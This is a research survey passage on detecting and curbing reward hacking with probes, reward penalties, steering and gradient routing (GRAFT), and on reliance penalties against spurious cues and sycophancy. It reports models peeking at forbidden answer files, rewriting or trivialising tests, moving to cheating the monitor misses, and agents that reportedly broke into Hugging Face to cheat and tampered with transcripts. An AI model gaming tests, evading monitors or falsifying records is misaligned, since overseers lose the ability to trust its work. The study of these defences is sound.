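Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports tests of three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common sets of agent tasks. Between 50% and 96% of runs involved reward hacking. Typically, the model recognised that it was in an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests or copied a solution from memory, so the figures include much milder behaviour than tampering with a grader.

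The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking a difference of means over simple synthetic examples of code. They then searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another described a network that turned aerial photographs into maps and back, and cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither passage is about coding, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general. Probes also detected some cases of reward hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed, which is useful because written records can be unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

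In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a similar signal without using any code. They wrote pairs of sentences in which one described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly, such as closing support tickets to raise a score and fixing the underlying problem. The difference between the model's mean activations on the two kinds of sentence gave a "shortcut" direction, which separated cheating from honest coding attempts with an AUROC of 0.97. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57, barely better than guessing.

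False alarm rates are harder to compare because researchers measure them on different material. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports a probe for Llama 3.3 that caught 95–99% of deceptive answers when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat. Honest work on a difficult coding task would probably cause more false alarms than ordinary chat. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) reports that monitors that read transcripts detected 80–90% of reward hacking and deliberate underperformance at a false alarm rate of 5%. Most alarms from such a monitor would still be false if cheating were rare.

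A simple check can sometimes detect cheating as well as a probe can. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a 0.5-billion-parameter model that learned to exploit a planted bug in an arithmetic checker. Probes detected the exploit almost perfectly, but so did searching the output for telltale strings. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment did not test whether probes are better at detecting subtle ones.

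### A puzzle with a forbidden file

Fel and colleagues used a sign of this kind to train Qwen3.5-9B on a number puzzle. The model reads numbers from a file and has to combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range containing the target. A second file, target.txt, contains the exact target, but the instructions forbid the model to open it.

A run that solves the puzzle on attempt n earns

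r = 0.8 + 0.2/n,

and a run that never solves it earns 0. Solving it at once therefore earns 1, and solving it on the second attempt earns 0.9. The model can get full reward by peeking at the forbidden file, or by noticing that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of runs for the same prompt, here 32, and compares each run's reward with the group's average. Training makes runs that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

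The penalty comes from a direction v in the activations at layer 19. The researchers estimated v in two ways. One was a probe trained on the original model's own runs, using activations at the marker that opens a permitted or forbidden tool call. The other was a difference of means from synthetic examples of honest and cheating solutions to general software tasks. They then scored each run in three steps:

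1. Project the activation at every token onto v and keep the highest value, M.
2. Subtract the group's average M and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is s, which is positive for runs that look more like cheating than the rest of the group.
3. Replace the reward r with r′ = r − λs, where λ is 0.4.

They reduced λ when the rewards in a group were close together, so that the penalty would not outweigh small differences in how well the runs had done.

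Suppose every peeking run has the same M and every honest run has the same lower one. If 5 of the 32 runs peek, close to the starting rate, s is 2.32 for the peeking runs and −0.43 for the honest ones. If 16 peek, s is 1 and −1. With λ at its full value, the penalised rewards are:

| Run | 5 of 32 runs peek | 16 of 32 runs peek |
|---|---|---|
| Peeks and solves the puzzle at once | 0.07 | 0.60 |
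| Solves it honestly on the second attempt | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Fails honestly | 0.17 | 0.40 |

An honest solution always beats peeking in this example, because peeking gains at most 0.2 in ordinary reward and loses at least 0.8 to the penalty. However, the score only compares each run with the others, so the penalty would disappear if all 32 runs peeked and had the same M.

### Changing the output or changing the score

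Training can reduce a penalty of this kind by changing what the model does or by changing how the probe scores it. Suppose a run that peeks has an M of 3, an honest run has an M of 1, and the model peeks 15% of the time. The average M is

0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.3.

Training could bring this down to 1 by making the model stop peeking. It could also do so by changing the model's layers so that M is 1 even in runs with peeking, while the model peeks as often as before.

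Whether training pushes directly for the second result depends on how developers calculate the update. If they treat the probe's score as a fixed number, like a grade from a human judge, the update changes only how likely the model is to produce that run again. If they let the update pass back through the probe into the activations it reads, training also favours changes to the model that would lower the score of exactly the same text.

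Even when developers treat the score as fixed during each update, the model's parameters still change, so the same text may later produce different activations and a different score. Developers can prevent this by reading the activations of a frozen model, as Prasad and colleagues did. Fel and colleagues tried all three arrangements. For the last one, they passed the policy's text through a frozen Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model, and scored it with a direction estimated in that model's activations.

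### Results on the puzzle and on chess

Ordinary training raised peeking from about 15% of runs to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Every penalty based on a cheating direction nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and the share of puzzles solved honestly reached 96–98% by the end. These results are averages over three training runs.

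Filtering was much less reliable, preventing cheating in only one of three training runs. The researchers removed every peeking run before GRPO compared the rewards, so training never reinforced those runs, but it also gave the model no reason to avoid peeking. Habits that often lead to peeking can still spread if they also appear in successful honest runs.

The effects carried over to chess, which none of the models had trained on in this experiment. Fel and colleagues gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, with the solution in a forbidden file called best_move.txt.

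| Model | Peeked | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary training on the number puzzle | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty scored on the policy's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty scored on the separate frozen model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

Less peeking alone would not explain the rise in honest solutions. Before training, the model solved about 37% of the chess puzzles on which it did not peek (26 out of 70). If it had only stopped peeking, and had done equally well on the puzzles where it used to peek, it would have solved about 37% of all the puzzles honestly, well below the 48–71% that the penalised models achieved. The penalised models may have become better at working with files and tools, or more persistent. The chess task is still very similar to the number puzzle, since both forbid the model to open one named file that contains the answer.

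The versions of the penalty differed more in their effect on the original probe, which the researchers re-tested on the original model's transcripts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted tool calls, so guessing gives 50%. When updates could pass through the probe, its accuracy fell from 98% to 57% by update 150. With the other versions, it was between 87% and 90%. A refitted linear probe reached 97–98% in every case.

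The policy had stopped peeking even where the original probe had failed, so the failure was not hiding continued cheating. But a developer who kept using that probe as an alarm would have lost most of its value without any visible change in behaviour. Treating the score as fixed reduced peeking just as much and did much less damage to the probe, so there is little reason to let updates pass through the probe in a case like this.

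### Penalties from less accurate monitors

Opening a file leaves an obvious record, so developers could have subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever it happened. None of the baselines tested this, so the puzzle does not show that developers needed to read the model's internals.

An earlier project did compare the two. In *Steering RL training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. When trained without any countermeasure, it found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps and eventually cheated in about 79% of answers. In another 14%, it gave a correct solution but still replaced the function.

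Using a perfect monitor to penalise every case of cheating kept the cheating rate at about 0%. Penalising with a probe worked equally well, although the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during training. A simulated monitor that was 90% accurate did worse because the model learned to cheat in one training run, which brought the average cheating rate to 15%.

The researchers suggest that the probe may respond to something that comes before cheating, such as a plan. The kind of error may also matter, because a false alarm lowers the reward for an honest answer, while a missed case rewards cheating. In the same project, a language model acting as judge was only about 50% accurate, but it caught 85–95% of the cheating, and using it as a penalty still gave some protection. The penalty also made the model being trained learn less about programming, as one would expect if it often penalised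 honest work.

Filtering was again weaker than penalising. The model learned to cheat in one training run filtered by the probe and in two of the three filtered by the language model. Even with a perfect monitor, filtering left a cheating rate of 0.9%, because the model kept trying to replace the tests in answers that were also correct. Across the runs where cheating broke out, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, which could mean that training was exploiting their mistakes, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

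### Steering away from cheating

Developers can also use a cheating direction to change a model's behaviour as it writes. This technique, called steering, usually means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations or partly removing the direction from them. Two studies of coding tasks reached very different conclusions about how well steering works.

Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. During training, they steered the models by removing any positive projection onto the shortcut direction. They compared this with reducing the reward based on the shortcut score, and with applying a penalty from Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. The table gives the share of test problems on which each trained model cheated.

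| Method | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Steering while generating answers | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Shortcut score subtracted from the reward | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Reward scaled down by the shortcut score | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The best method multiplies the reward by

1 − α/(1 + e^(−z))

when z, the shortcut score relative to the group, is above zero. The fraction 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is always above one half for these answers. With α at 1, they keep up to half of their reward. With α at 2, the value used in the table, the multiplier is negative, so an answer that looks even slightly more like a shortcut than its group's average loses its whole reward or worse. This probably explains why cheating by Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised α from 1 to 2.

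The paper describes taking the score at the last token of the prompt, but then every answer to the same prompt would have the same score and none could stand out. The researchers presumably took it from the answers instead. Even the best result leaves far more cheating than the penalty in the number puzzle did.

According to Wu and Tang, steering is weak because the model can learn ways around the blocked direction. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by steering a model that had finished training. They gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with corrupted tests, which no honest solution could pass, and let it work for up to 120 turns. Without steering, it cheated in 27% of runs.

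They calculated a direction from labelled sentences in which the model either cheated or declined to. One way to use it is to subtract a fixed amount of the direction at every token. Another is to cap the projection,

new activation = z − max(0, p − τ) v,

where p is the projection of z onto v and τ is the cap. With a cap of −8, a projection of −5 falls to −8, while a projection of −10 stays the same. Capping therefore leaves many tokens alone, which should do less harm to the model's other abilities. They also trained directions specifically to make sentences committing to cheat less likely and honest ones more likely.

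| Method | Cheated on impossible tasks | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 75% |
| Projection capped at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Projection capped at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Projection capped at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Trained direction added (strength 16) | 0% | 82% |
| Written rules against reward hacking | 2% | 77% |

The written rules did about as well as steering and needed no access to the activations. But most of their benefit disappeared when the researchers added a sentence telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that any conflicting rule did not apply. Steering is plausibly harder to override this way, but the researchers did not report trying the same attack on the steered model.

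Each figure rests on 60 runs, two for each of 30 tasks. Zero cases in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and the apparent improvement from 75% to 82% on the original tasks could easily be chance. The researchers chose ten of the 30 tasks because the model had cheated on them before, so 27% is not its usual rate of cheating.

Steering with the direction from the labelled sentences reduced cheating from 42% to 28% on a set of tasks without code, after the researchers adjusted its strength for these tasks. A direction trained for these tasks reduced cheating to 6%, but 11% of the answers were unusable, compared with 4% without steering. The direction may also partly represent finishing a task. Meek and colleagues found that sentences declining to cheat often came just before the model submitted its work, so steering towards them also pushes the model to submit.

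We cannot attribute the difference between these results and Wu and Tang's to learning alone, because the models, tasks and directions also differed. But the difference fits the pattern in the number puzzle, where training altered the activations when doing so could reduce the penalty. Steering a finished model avoids that pressure, but it does not prevent the model from learning to cheat during training.

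### Confining what the model learns from cheating

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, called GRAFT. It lets the model learn to cheat, but is meant to confine the cheating to a part of the network that can be removed. GRAFT needs a monitor that catches some of the cheating, but the monitor can be a simple rule that doesn't read the model's activations.

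Before training, the researchers add two sets of neurons to every layer, called "retain" and "forget". Only these neurons learn. Both sets are active while the model works on its tasks, except on some tasks where the researchers switch off the forget neurons so that the model can work without them later. Training updates both sets unless the monitor flags a run, in which case it updates only the forget neurons, at double strength. At the end, the researchers delete the forget neurons.

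The monitor never changes the reward, which avoids a problem with penalties. In one of the paper's small experiments, the model earns 1 point for answering a question correctly and 0.1 for using a word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but misses "indeed".

| Answer | Reward | Reward after a penalty of 1 on flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | 1.0 | 1.0 |
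| "A banana is actually yellow." | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The size of the penalty is invented. "Actually" and "indeed" get the same reward without a penalty. Adding the penalty gives the highest reward to the answer the monitor misses, so training favours that answer. Under GRAFT the rewards stay equal, so a policy gets no extra reward for moving from detected to undetected cheating.

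The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on a similar arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned both a solution and the code that tested it. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every instance of the first kind of cheating, but only that kind.

With no countermeasure, the model learned to use trivial tests in most runs. Penalising flagged runs eliminated the trivial tests, but the model then removed the rule about reusing numbers in about 26% of runs. The monitor detected no cheating by this model. With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of runs during training, but after the researchers deleted the forget neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. In a version of the task that allowed no cheating, the model's solve rate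 was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers updated both sets of neurons on every run and then deleted one set, the model still cheated in about 22% of runs, so GRAFT needed the monitor's information.

Another method compared with GRAFT adds a cheating direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, so that the model has less need to learn the behaviour itself. The method reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model learned less arithmetic than with GRAFT.

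It is not fully clear why deleting the forget neurons also prevents cheating that the monitor misses. In the arithmetic puzzle, the model may have had little reason to look for other exploits, because it was already earning full reward with trivial tests. But GRAFT also worked in some small experiments where undetected forms of cheating appeared throughout training. In those experiments, the forget neurons may have learned something common to detected and undetected cheating, which left the retain neurons less to learn. If the two had little in common, deleting the forget neurons would not help against the undetected cheating.

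GRAFT can also remove useful skills that end up in the forget neurons, and a model trained with it sometimes did worse at its task than one trained with a penalty. If the model cheats in every run, it never produces an honest solution to learn from. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks in which they knew penalties would fail, so their results do not show how often penalties fail in practice. In their shorter account, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026), they describe the evidence as limited to small models and simple monitors.

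A concept reading could in principle serve as GRAFT's monitor. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports that steering directions were not precise enough to sort cheating from honest solutions in realistic tasks. Using a direction to set the starting values of the removable part worked better, suppressing about 63% of the cheating without labelled examples. Methods that used labelled examples nearly eliminated it.

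### What the puzzle leaves untested

The penalty covered the number puzzle's only known form of cheating, which was opening target.txt. If the model had stopped doing this, it would have had no other obvious way to cheat, so the experiment could not have produced the shift that Ward and colleagues saw. The difference of means from general software tasks did not depend on examples of peeking, so it may represent cheating in general and also cover exploits that a rule misses. A direct test would apply the same penalty in Ward and colleagues' puzzle, with a direction estimated only from trivial tests, and count how often the model removed the rule about reusing numbers.

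The model could also get full reward through an easy, permitted shortcut, by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range. In the worked example with 16 peeking runs, peeking earned 0.60 after the penalty and an honest failure earned 0.40, so training would still favour peeking if no honest run could succeed. The same calculation gives this result whenever between 20% and 80% of the runs peek. A larger λ would remove this range, but would also make any mistake in the reading more harmful.

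Wu and Tang's experiments suggest that models are more likely to return to cheating when solving problems honestly earns them little reward. Their models first tried to cheat by rewriting the tests, but their own solutions couldn't pass the new tests. From about step 10 they mostly tried to solve the problems properly. This earned little reward, and after about step 25 they went back to cheating, this time by replacing the tests with print statements that could not fail. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

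Fel and colleagues trained a model with nine billion parameters, and the other experiments that used penalties in training had models no larger than that. More capable models can find more ways to cheat, and they may also find outputs that a probe scores wrongly. But they may also represent cheating more clearly, which would make the probe more accurate. The puzzle can't show which effect would be stronger, because the model achieved nearly perfect performance honestly and had almost nothing left to gain from outputs that the probe scored wrongly.

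## Stopping a model from relying on an unwanted concept

The penalties in the number puzzle discouraged runs that showed signs of cheating. Developers can't penalise signs of every concept this way, because a model often has good reason to represent a concept. For example, a chatbot has to recognise that a user disagrees with it, but the disagreement alone should not change its answer to a factual question. In such cases, developers can instead penalise the model for relying on the concept, which means changing its decision when the concept changes. The model can then still represent the concept.

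### The penalty and its two main forms

Fel and colleagues train the model to minimise

task loss + λ × (average of ν²),

where the task loss measures the model's errors, ν measures how strongly the decision depends on the concept in one example, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Squaring ν means that dependence in either direction counts.

The simplest version of ν uses the gradient of the decision score s, which lists how fast s changes as each entry of the activation z changes. If v is the concept's direction,

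ν = ∇s(z) · v.

The other main version multiplies this by the concept's strength in the example:

ν = (∇s(z) · v) × (z · v).

Suppose an activation has one entry for a bird's species and one for the background, and the score for "waterbird" is 2 × species + 3 × background. The background's direction is (0, 1) and the gradient is (2, 3), so the first version gives 3 for every picture. The second gives 0 for a picture with a background strength of 0 and 6 for one with a strength of 2, which is exactly how much that picture's score would fall if the background's contribution were removed.

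*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) had already used the gradient version before this work, penalising the same squared quantity in image classifiers. One of these classifiers had learned to treat a collar as a sign that a person's hair was not blond, because many of the dark-haired men in its training pictures wore suits.

### Birds on the wrong background

Fel and colleagues tested the penalties on Waterbirds, a standard task in which a model sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. In their version, all 2,066 training birds appeared on the matching background, so a model could classify every training picture correctly from the background alone.

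The two-entry example shows why the labels can't correct this. Let a waterbird on water be (1, 1) and a landbird on land be (−1, −1). Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the waterbird a score of 2 and the landbird −2. A waterbird on land is (1, −1), and the three sets of weights give it 2, 0 and −2. Only the first set classifies it correctly, and a penalty on the background's weight selects that set without lowering training accuracy.

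The researchers tested the models on 256 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst. When training could change every layer, ordinary training reached 51.6%, about the same as guessing. Adding a penalty at the last layer raised this to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on which version of the penalty was used.

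The researchers got the missing information from the paired pictures of 64 birds described earlier, which let them estimate the background's direction without species labels. A developer who could not vary the background separately from the bird would not have had these pairs.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty. In a test with the image network frozen, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference of means, about 80% with an ordinary probe's direction, and only 61–63% with a direction chosen purely to predict the background as well as possible. This gap fits the earlier distinction between detecting a concept and changing it.

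Developers can also make a penalty depend on another concept. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise golf balls by the tee when one was visible and by the ball otherwise. In pictures with a tee, hiding the tee lowered the classifier's score by about 27%, compared with about 7% for hiding the ball.

### When the concept moves

A penalty on one fixed direction becomes less effective if the layers below it can change. Suppose the bird classifier has reached the correct weights, (2, 0), and the penalty still acts on the original background direction, (0, 1). The lower layers then change so that the first entry becomes species + 0.5 × background. The score is now 2 × species + background, so it depends on the background again. But the penalty is still zero, because the weight on the second entry is zero.

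Re-estimating the direction from the same pairs of pictures gives a multiple of (0.5, 1), and the penalty becomes positive again. Training can then change the weights to (2, −1), which cancels the effect of the background.

Training pushes towards such a change whenever the background would help reduce the remaining errors. Fel and colleagues show in a simple linear model that the new encoding grows in proportion to the correlation between those errors and the concept. It also grows along directions that the score already depends on, as in the example. Dreyer and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing every layer up to the one with the penalty, but this prevents those layers from learning anything else.

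The faster a concept's direction changes, the more often it needs to be re-estimated. When Fel and colleagues updated the direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they updated it every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew back between updates.

Very frequent updates can cause a different problem, in which the network still uses the concept but a linear probe can barely detect it. In a small artificial network, the researchers removed the unwanted concept's direction and re-estimated it at least every ten steps. A linear probe then found almost no trace of the concept, but the network was still 80% accurate on a task where no model could exceed about 65% without using it. The network had encoded the concept in combination with other features, and later layers could decode it. The experiment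 removed the direction instead of applying a penalty, so it shows a possible failure but doesn't measure how often penalties fail.

A model can also lower the penalty that multiplies by the concept's strength by no longer representing the background, even if it doesn't learn to ignore it. In the last-layer bird test, the most accurate penalties brought the original background detector close to chance, whereas the plain gradient left it almost perfect. Developers who want to keep monitoring the concept therefore have a reason to prefer the plain gradient. They could also treat the concept's strength as a fixed number when calculating each update, which removes the incentive to erase the concept.

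### Letting another model choose the suspects

In the bird test, people already knew that the background was the problem. Fel and colleagues also tried having another model identify the unwanted concept, in a test on chest X-rays. The classifier had to recognise a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did.

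For each of the 120 sparse autoencoder features that best separated the two groups of patients, Claude Opus 5.5 looked at the five X-rays on which the feature was strongest and scored how likely the feature was to be a misleading cue. With a prompt that told it about the drains, it picked out 24 features that marked tubes. Another prompt didn't mention drains and asked only for cues that were not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung. With that prompt, it picked out 38 features, including ones for heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders as well as tubes.

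The researchers used these features to sort X-rays by how strongly they showed the suspect cues, then estimated several directions from the differences. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. Training on a balanced set, in which drains did not predict the disease, raised it to 56.0%. Some of the penalties based on Claude's choices did as well or better.

The method still relied on drain labels. The researchers estimated the directions using X-rays from a set they had balanced with those labels, and they chose the penalty's settings by its accuracy on patients with known drain status. The result is also modest in medical terms, since 56% is only slightly better than guessing. Each group in the final test had 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

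### Preference data as a flawed proxy

A language model trained on preference data can learn to rely on unwanted properties, much as the bird classifier relied on backgrounds, because training also rewards whatever happens to accompany the preferred answers, such as cheerfulness or heavy formatting. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that this reliance can persist even with unlimited preference data. The paper proposes adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted property.

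Bhalla and colleagues describe four other ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait.

| Intervention | What developers do during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remove the examples, or the words within them, that a detector links to the trait |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction to show the trait, then leave it out after training |
| Steering | Add the trait's direction to the activations, then stop after training |
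| Changing the reward | Subtract a multiple of the trait's score from the reward |

Asking a model for a trait during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a cheerful or a neutral answer, but the training data favour cheerful answers by nine to one. Training would normally have to raise the odds of a cheerful answer from 1 to 9. If a temporary instruction has already raised them to 9, training has nothing left to change, and the odds should return to about 1 when developers remove the instruction. Steering works the same way, but uses a direction instead of an instruction. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the trait, and show that all four methods can be understood as removing the trait's contribution to the reward.

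### Planted traits and real data

To test the methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and working goblins into answers. For each trait, they rewrote the example responses for 5% of the prompts to show it. For 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they paired a preferred answer that had the trait with a neutral rejected one.

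This was enough to teach every trait. In the goblin experiment, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to standard test questions. All four interventions reduced the traits substantially, although filtering individual words was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which isn't tied to particular words. The conditions were favourable because the researchers knew exactly which trait they had planted and could generate clean examples of it.

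The results were more mixed on Dolci, a real preference dataset used to train the open OLMo models. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, usually changed other kinds too, such as tables and emojis. Sparse autoencoder features caused fewer of these side effects than linear probes, but also reduced the targeted formatting less. Word filtering and changing the reward worked best overall.

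Training on Dolci also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made them refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Inoculation prompting did not consistently help.

Rare behaviours were the hardest to prevent. The researchers tried to stop a model from flattering users about their physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising test questions and inventing links to support services. The best intervention reduced each behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

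### Prompting and steering compared

Inoculation prompting and steering rest on the same idea but have different effects. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of an "evil" character and had another model rate its answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the ratings after training the ordinary model on strongly evil examples. It also shows how much each method changed the rating of an already evil model, compared with training it further without a defence.

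| Method | Rating after training the ordinary model | Change for a model that was already evil |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.7 | – |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | −0.7 |
| Steering | 33.3 | −61.0 |

The two methods were about equally good at preventing the trait, but only steering did much to reverse it. To see why, the researchers measured whether each training update pushed the activations towards or away from the evil direction. The push was towards evil without a defence and close to zero with inoculation prompting, while steering turned it away from evil. Forcing the push away from evil throughout a short training run cut the rating from 90.0 to 0.5. But the push is only part of the explanation, since inoculation prompting worked just as well after the researchers removed the push along that direction entirely.

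Both defences also interfered with harmless learning. When the researchers wrote all the evil examples in capital letters, an undefended model used capitals 99% of the time, but the defended models used them only 51–55% of the time. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but also stopped the model from learning to use capitals. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a similar case where inoculating a model against playfulness also kept it from learning empathy.

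According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used inoculation prompting against reward hacking when training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but the method gives only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Filtering, inoculation prompting and changing the reward can all fail when no particular example contains the unwanted trait. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a case in the training of OLMo-3-7B (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). To measure sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, they asked the model factual multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and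 32% of the time after it.

The preference data contained almost nothing like this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false assumption, it was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so the examples, taken individually, favored disagreeing with mistaken users.

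The likely cause was the pair of models that wrote the answers. For about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. DPO rewards an answer according to how much more likely the preferred writer is to produce it than the rejected writer:

reward ≈ ln(probability under the preferred writer / probability under the rejected writer).

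The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one, so a student trained to resemble the large model and not the small one may also learn to give in to users, even if neither model does so in the training data. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to make the small model's answers the preferred ones, the student's sycophancy rate fell from 35% to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models used to write the answers, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

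Filtering fails here because there is no small set of bad examples to remove. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that a probe linked most strongly to sycophancy, but the behaviour did not decrease. Fel and colleagues repeated the search with a better direction and a language model as judge. The judge marked fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of these were among the rejected answers than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy only slightly.

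Fel and colleagues then left the data unchanged and added a penalty that discourages the model's decision score from depending on the sycophancy direction. In DPO, this score is the margin by which the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one, compared with the starting model. In the run they describe in most detail, they estimated the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the pre-DPO model had either given in to a challenge or held its position, and updated it every ten steps.

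The version that multiplies the gradient by the concept's strength kept sycophancy near its level before DPO, and the model's average score on six standard tests was about as high as after ordinary DPO. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Steering with the same direction did moderately well. Filtering, inoculation prompting and changing the reward did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything.

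Changing the reward can do little here because the preferred and rejected answers hardly differ in how sycophantic they are. Fel and colleagues suspect that the reliance penalty and steering succeeded because they change the direction of each update, so the model learns from the same examples without becoming more sycophantic. This can't be the whole explanation, since other versions of the reliance penalty did not work, such as one that replaced the concept's strength with its strength in another example.

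The sycophancy direction remained readable. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during training, and a refitted linear probe still separated the two kinds of reply perfectly.

These experiments measure sycophancy narrowly. The conversations used to estimate the direction and those used to test the model both involved challenges to multiple-choice answers, so the results may not apply to flattery or to agreement with a user's politics. The test also counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, so it would not show whether the model had become less likely to accept valid corrections.

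Developers could also change how they produce the data. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing writers with similar levels of sycophancy. When they used only the part of the data in which GPT-4.1 had chosen among answers from 23 models, sycophancy rose less than half as much. Choosing writers this way requires new data, however, and writers matched on sycophancy can still differ in other traits.

### What the designer has to know

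A reliance penalty works only on a concept that someone has already identified as unwanted. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises this objection to existing methods, citing the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, including when it gives personal advice. Researchers had not predicted this, so they could not have prepared a direction to penalise.

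Auditing the data can reveal some problems before training. Bhalla and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features in the preferred and rejected answers of Dolci, and used the comparison to predict how groups of features would change after DPO. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in those changes. The comparison also led them to find that the data encouraged compliance with harmful requests. But such an audit would probably have missed the sycophancy in OLMo, because the examples showed so little sign of it. Blank and colleagues located its source by testing the model before and after each stage of training.

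The designer also needs examples that separate the concept from what usually accompanies it, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. Someone must also decide that the model should never use the concept for the task in question. A chest drain is a poor reason to diagnose a collapsed lung, but a user's objection is sometimes a good reason to reconsider an answer. A penalty that makes a model ignore all objections would make it ignore useful evidence as well as social pressure.

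All of these reliance experiments used fixed training examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new ones. Developers could apply the penalty to the reward model so that it can detect when an answer agrees with the user without scoring the answer higher for it. Fel and colleagues mention this use but did not train a policy on such a reward model, so its effect on reward hacking is unknown.

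## Training against readings of harm and dishonesty

In the number puzzle, the ordinary reward still defined the goal, and the concept reading only corrected that reward. Researchers have also used readings of toxicity, harm or dishonesty as the main training signal. The reading is then the proxy objective, and any answer that scores low enough satisfies it, even a useless one.

### Toxicity

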